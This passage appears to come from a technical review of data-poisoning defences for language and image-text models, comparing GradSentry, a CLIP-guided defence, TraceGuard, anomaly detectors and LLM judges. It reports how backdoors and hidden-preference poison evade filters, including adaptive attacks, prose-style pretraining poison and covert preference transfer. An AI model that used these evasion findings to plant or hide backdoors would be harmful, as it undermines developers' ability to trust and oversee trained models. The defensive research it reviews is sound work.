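The main tests used Llama-2-7B, four question-answering datasets and a 10% poison rate. The four attacks used rare tokens, a fixed sentence, words spread over different parts of the prompt, or a biblical writing style as the trigger. GradSentry had 100% recall in all 16 combinations of attack and dataset, and no attack succeeded after filtering. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the paper's F1 scores.

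| Dataset | Attack success without a filter | Recall | False positive rate with 10% poison | Removed from clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 49.8–99.0% | 100% | 8–10% | 10.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 94.0–99.5% | 100% | under 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CoQA | 95.0–99.0% | 100% | under 0.1% | 0.1% |
| NQ | 95.9–99.1% | 100% | 0.5–0.6% | 0.6% |

The results varied much more by dataset than by attack. On WebQA, the scores of clean and poisoned examples overlapped, so removing all the poisoned examples also removed many clean ones. GraCeFul, an earlier filter that clusters gradients, missed about a tenth of the WebQA poison, but the attacks failed with it too, so a filter did not need to catch every poisoned example in this test.

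GradSentry kept its 100% recall at poison rates from 1% to 90%. At rates of 50% and above, its average F1 score was 98.8%, compared with 50% or less for the two clustering filters. At rates of 5% and below, its average F1 score fell to 82.4%, because false positives make up more of the removals when there is little poison. A very low rate would also leave no second peak, so the filter would fall back on its fixed threshold. The best threshold ranged from about 0.70 for some models to 0.80 for others, so a fixed value will not suit all of them.

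The score may partly measure the length of the output. For one example, the gradient is

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - e_{y_t})\,h_t^\top,$$

where $p_t$ contains the predicted probabilities for token $t$, $e_{y_t}$ marks the correct token and $h_t$ is the model's internal state. A sum of $T$ such terms has at most $T$ nonzero singular values, so the score cannot exceed $\ln T / \ln 16$. If the loss covers only the answer, a four-token answer cannot score above 0.5, and a score above 0.75 requires more than eight tokens. All four attacks used the same output, a phrase inviting the reader to click a link, which is longer than many trivia answers. The experiments do not show whether GradSentry would catch poison that replaces one short answer with another.

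Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew how GradSentry works. This attacker added ordinary sentences to the question and part of the correct answer to the output. GradSentry still removed all the poisoned samples. However, the attacker kept the phrase with the link, so the test does not rule out the explanation based on length.

### Using CLIP as an outside judge of labels

GradSentry takes its scores from a model that has not yet trained on the suspect data. Image filters can do the same with CLIP, a public model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP gives matching images and texts similar representations, so it can classify an image by comparing it with the class names, without training on the suspect data.

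Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, combine CLIP with a network trained on the suspect data for five epochs. Each sample gets two losses:

$$S_i^{\text{CLIP}} = -\log p_{\text{CLIP}}(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad S_i^{\text{model}} = -\log p_{\text{model}}(y_i \mid x_i).$$

An image of a plane labelled "bird" should have a high loss under CLIP, which was not trained on the attacker's labels. A clean-label poisoned sample, such as a correctly labelled bird image that contains the trigger, should have an unusually low loss under the suspect network, which has learned the trigger. The method ranks the samples by each loss and treats those with a very high CLIP loss or a very low network loss as poisoned. Samples with neither sign form the clean set, and an intermediate group is left out of both sets.

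The method then fine-tunes the backdoored network instead of training a new one. It reinforces the labels in the clean set, makes the network unlearn those in the suspicious set, and moves its predictions for the suspicious images closer to CLIP's. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, this reduced the average success rate of eleven attacks from 97.2% to 0.2%, and clean accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.2%. The average attack success rate was at most 1.0% on CIFAR-100, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet. The whole defence took under three minutes.

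CLIP avoids part of the problem with loss-based filters, because its loss on mislabelled poison does not depend on how quickly the suspect network learns the trigger. The test for clean-label poison still depends on that speed, and networks may not learn a scarce trigger within five epochs. The method also relies on mismatches between images and their labels, but in a dataset of images and captions, an attacker can write captions that fit the images.

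### TraceGuard: agreement among rankings

*TraceGuard* filters image-text data without training any model on it. Like the strongest-feature filter, it assumes that a small group of poisoned examples must push the model in the same direction to have an effect. It also assumes that this similarity leaves traces in the corpus, which could include a repeated phrase or similar captions on very different pictures.

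The filter looks for these traces with six features computed by fixed CLIP encoders. Let $e_x$ and $e_y$ denote the representations of an image and its text. For each image, the filter finds the $k = 10$ most similar images, $\mathcal N_x(i)$, and checks whether their texts are also similar:

$$S_{x\to y}(i) = \frac1k \sum_{j\in\mathcal N_x(i)} \langle e_y(y_i), e_y(y_j)\rangle.$$

A low value means that the text does not fit the texts of similar images. The second feature reverses the roles of image and text. Two more features measure other disagreements between neighbours in image space and neighbours in text space. The last two measure how often a short phrase occurs in the corpus and how much better the text fits its neighbours when the filter deletes that phrase.

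No feature works against every attack, and rare but harmless examples can have extreme values. *TraceGuard* therefore combines the features into five rankings and counts how many of them place an example in the top 10%. It then takes the ranking that agrees best with the others and decides how far down to cut. For the top fraction $p$ of this ranking, let $c$ be the average count inside the group minus the average outside it. The filter chooses the $p$ that maximises

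$$p\,(c - 2), \qquad \text{with } c \ge 1.$$

If the contrast $c$ is 4.0 for the top 5%, 3.5 for the top 10% and 2.5 for the top 20%, the three values are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.10, so the filter picks the top 10%. A final step can replace this group with one whose samples share an uncommon phrase or one set apart by a sharp drop in the scores. In one attack, this refinement and the final choice of group raised recall from 5% to 100% and lowered the false positive rate from 20.1% to 4.4%.

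The developers tested 19 attack configurations, covering image-text pretraining, fine-tuning of models that answer questions about images, and image encoders. The table compares *TraceGuard* with CLIPScore, which removes pairs whose image and text match poorly, and VDC, which uses other models to check whether the image and text are consistent. Each cell gives recall, then the false positive rate.

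| Attack | CLIPScore | VDC | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch Backdoor | 97.4%, 4.6% | 98.4%, 31.0% | 100%, 4.5% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7%, 4.1% | 93.8%, 31.1% | 91.3%, 4.1% |
| Shadowcast | 0%, 5.2% | 14.0%, 23.4% | 100%, 7.4% |
| BadMLLM | 6.5%, 4.4% | 11.6%, 7.8% | 99.5%, 16.2% |
| CBV | 7.6%, 4.9% | 8.0%, 10.6% | 90.0%, 5.8% |
| Mean of all 19 | 36.5%, 4.6% | 46.9%, 23.0% | 98.4%, 5.4% |

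Checking whether images match their captions worked well against some attacks but missed nearly all the poison in others. *TraceGuard* detected at least 90% of the poison in every configuration. After retraining, the attack's success measure was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 configurations, although one of those attacks had succeeded only 0.02% of the time without a defence. *TraceGuard* failed most clearly against ToxicTextCLIP, whose success rate was 93.1% before filtering and 94.0% afterwards. When the developers removed only the detected poison, the rate was still 79.0%, but removing all the poison lowered it to 1.6%.

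Basing the removal amount on the data made a large difference. In a test with five attacks, removing a fixed 5% left success rates between 59% and 100%, while *TraceGuard* left at most 3.2%. But the filter missed the poison from BadCLIP++, one of the attacks on image-text pretraining, at all four poison rates tested below 5%. Adjusting the removal amount cannot help if the ranking does not find the poison, and a few hundred poisoned examples in a web-sized corpus would be far below these rates.

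An attacker who knows the method can also evade it, though doing so sometimes weakens the attack. In one test, changing both images and texts reduced recall against BadCLIP++ to 1%, but the attack's success without a defence also fell, from 87.4% to 8.1%. Disguising another attack weakened it less. When the attacker alternated between two wordings, recall fell to 12.7% and attack success after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%.

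On clean data, *TraceGuard* removed 5–10% of each single-source dataset and 20% of a mixture of sources. Its selection rule always removes some data, even from a clean dataset, because when no group has enough contrast, the filter still removes the smallest fraction it tests.

### Poison that reads like ordinary text

Text anomaly detectors look for examples that differ from normal writing. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested three of them on poison designed to make a model reveal questions that other people had contributed to its fine-tuning data. This attack differs from a backdoor with a fixed output, but the filtering task is similar. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples and let each detector flag 2% of the data. Each detector ran separately on the instructions, the responses and the two together.

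CVDD, a detector that used only the responses, had the best F1 score, 0.378. It found 39% of the poisoned examples, and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Of the other eight detector settings, three found some of the poisoned examples and five found none.

 

Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicate texts before running the detectors, which may have hidden useful evidence of the poisoning. Judging by the reported figures, the poisoned examples had only about five distinct instructions. Counting repeated instructions might have worked better than looking for strange ones, although legitimate datasets also repeat instructions.

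They also asked a language model to judge each example's relevance, safety and respect for privacy. It flagged 4% of the poisoned examples, and under 2% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, which is no better than choosing at random.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, gave the judge much more help by telling it the target and the method of the attack. Their poison consists of short, ordinary answers written by a model with a hidden preference, such as a fondness for the United Kingdom. The researchers removed every answer that visibly referred to the preference, but other models trained on the rest still acquired it. The judge flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned samples. The same kind of judge caught every sample in a standard attack that inserts an odd word, so language models can screen out conspicuous poison.

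The table shows how often, after each defence, GPT-4.1 mini named the attacker's target when asked for its favourite in a category. The baseline, random removal, discards 10% of the data. For the last column, another model rewrote every answer.

| Target | Random removal | Clustering | Spectral | SPECTRE | Informed judge | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 56% | 72% | 56% | 46% | 32% |
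| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 64% | 78% | 82% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 49% | 65% | 57% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 30% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Rewriting lowered the average from 60% to 33%, a larger effect than the "marginal" one Draganov and colleagues describe. The remaining preference was still strong, since models trained on clean data almost never named these targets.

The test was unusually hard for filters because every sample in these datasets was poisoned, so removing some left a smaller dataset that was still 100% poisoned. That matters because this attack's strength depended on the share of poisoned samples, not their number. 2,000 poisoned samples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite. The difference may be because clean data rarely contain a backdoor's trigger and so do little to counteract it, but can directly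 dilute a general preference. Draganov and colleagues also built a version with a trigger, in which half of the data was clean, and it also survived the informed judge and rewriting.

Pretraining poison can look equally ordinary. The documents that worked best for Hu and colleagues described the backdoor's behaviour in plain prose, such as technical notes, instead of showing it in conversations. When the trigger was a common type of file path, the backdoor worked on 92.7% of prompts with the prose documents and 3.2% with the conversations. They argue that filters would need near-perfect recall against such poison, though they did not test one. Inspecting the finished model is not a dependable fallback. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) found no method that reliably exposed every backdoor in about 800 poisoned models.

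### Why these filters make one pass

GradSentry, *TraceGuard*, the text anomaly detectors and the language-model judges are one-shot filters. The CLIP-guided defence also splits the data only once, before its unlearning stage. None retrains a scoring model on filtered data and scores again.

Saving compute is a good reason for this in pretraining. By a common estimate, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running the model takes two. Developers often train on each document only once, so scoring the whole corpus with a model of the same size takes about a third as much compute as training on it. Confusion training's six rounds would use the equivalent of 1.8 training runs for training on its shrinking datasets and another two for scoring the full corpus six times, all before the final model starts training. A single pass with a scoring model one tenth the size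 would take about 3% of the compute of a training run.

Iterative filtering takes less compute in fine-tuning, where a dataset may contain only a few thousand examples. A defender could filter with GradSentry, fine-tune on what remains and score everything again, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

A small scoring model could also reduce the computation needed for iterative filtering in pretraining. Training a 600-million-parameter model on the largest corpus used by Souly and colleagues would take less than 5% of the computation needed for their 13-billion-parameter model, and their small models learned the gibberish backdoor from the same 250 documents. But small models don't learn every backdoor as well as large ones. Hu and colleagues' attack with the file-path trigger succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for a 600-million-parameter model and 92.7% for a 4-billion-parameter model, so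 a small scoring model could miss poisoned samples that work on the final model.
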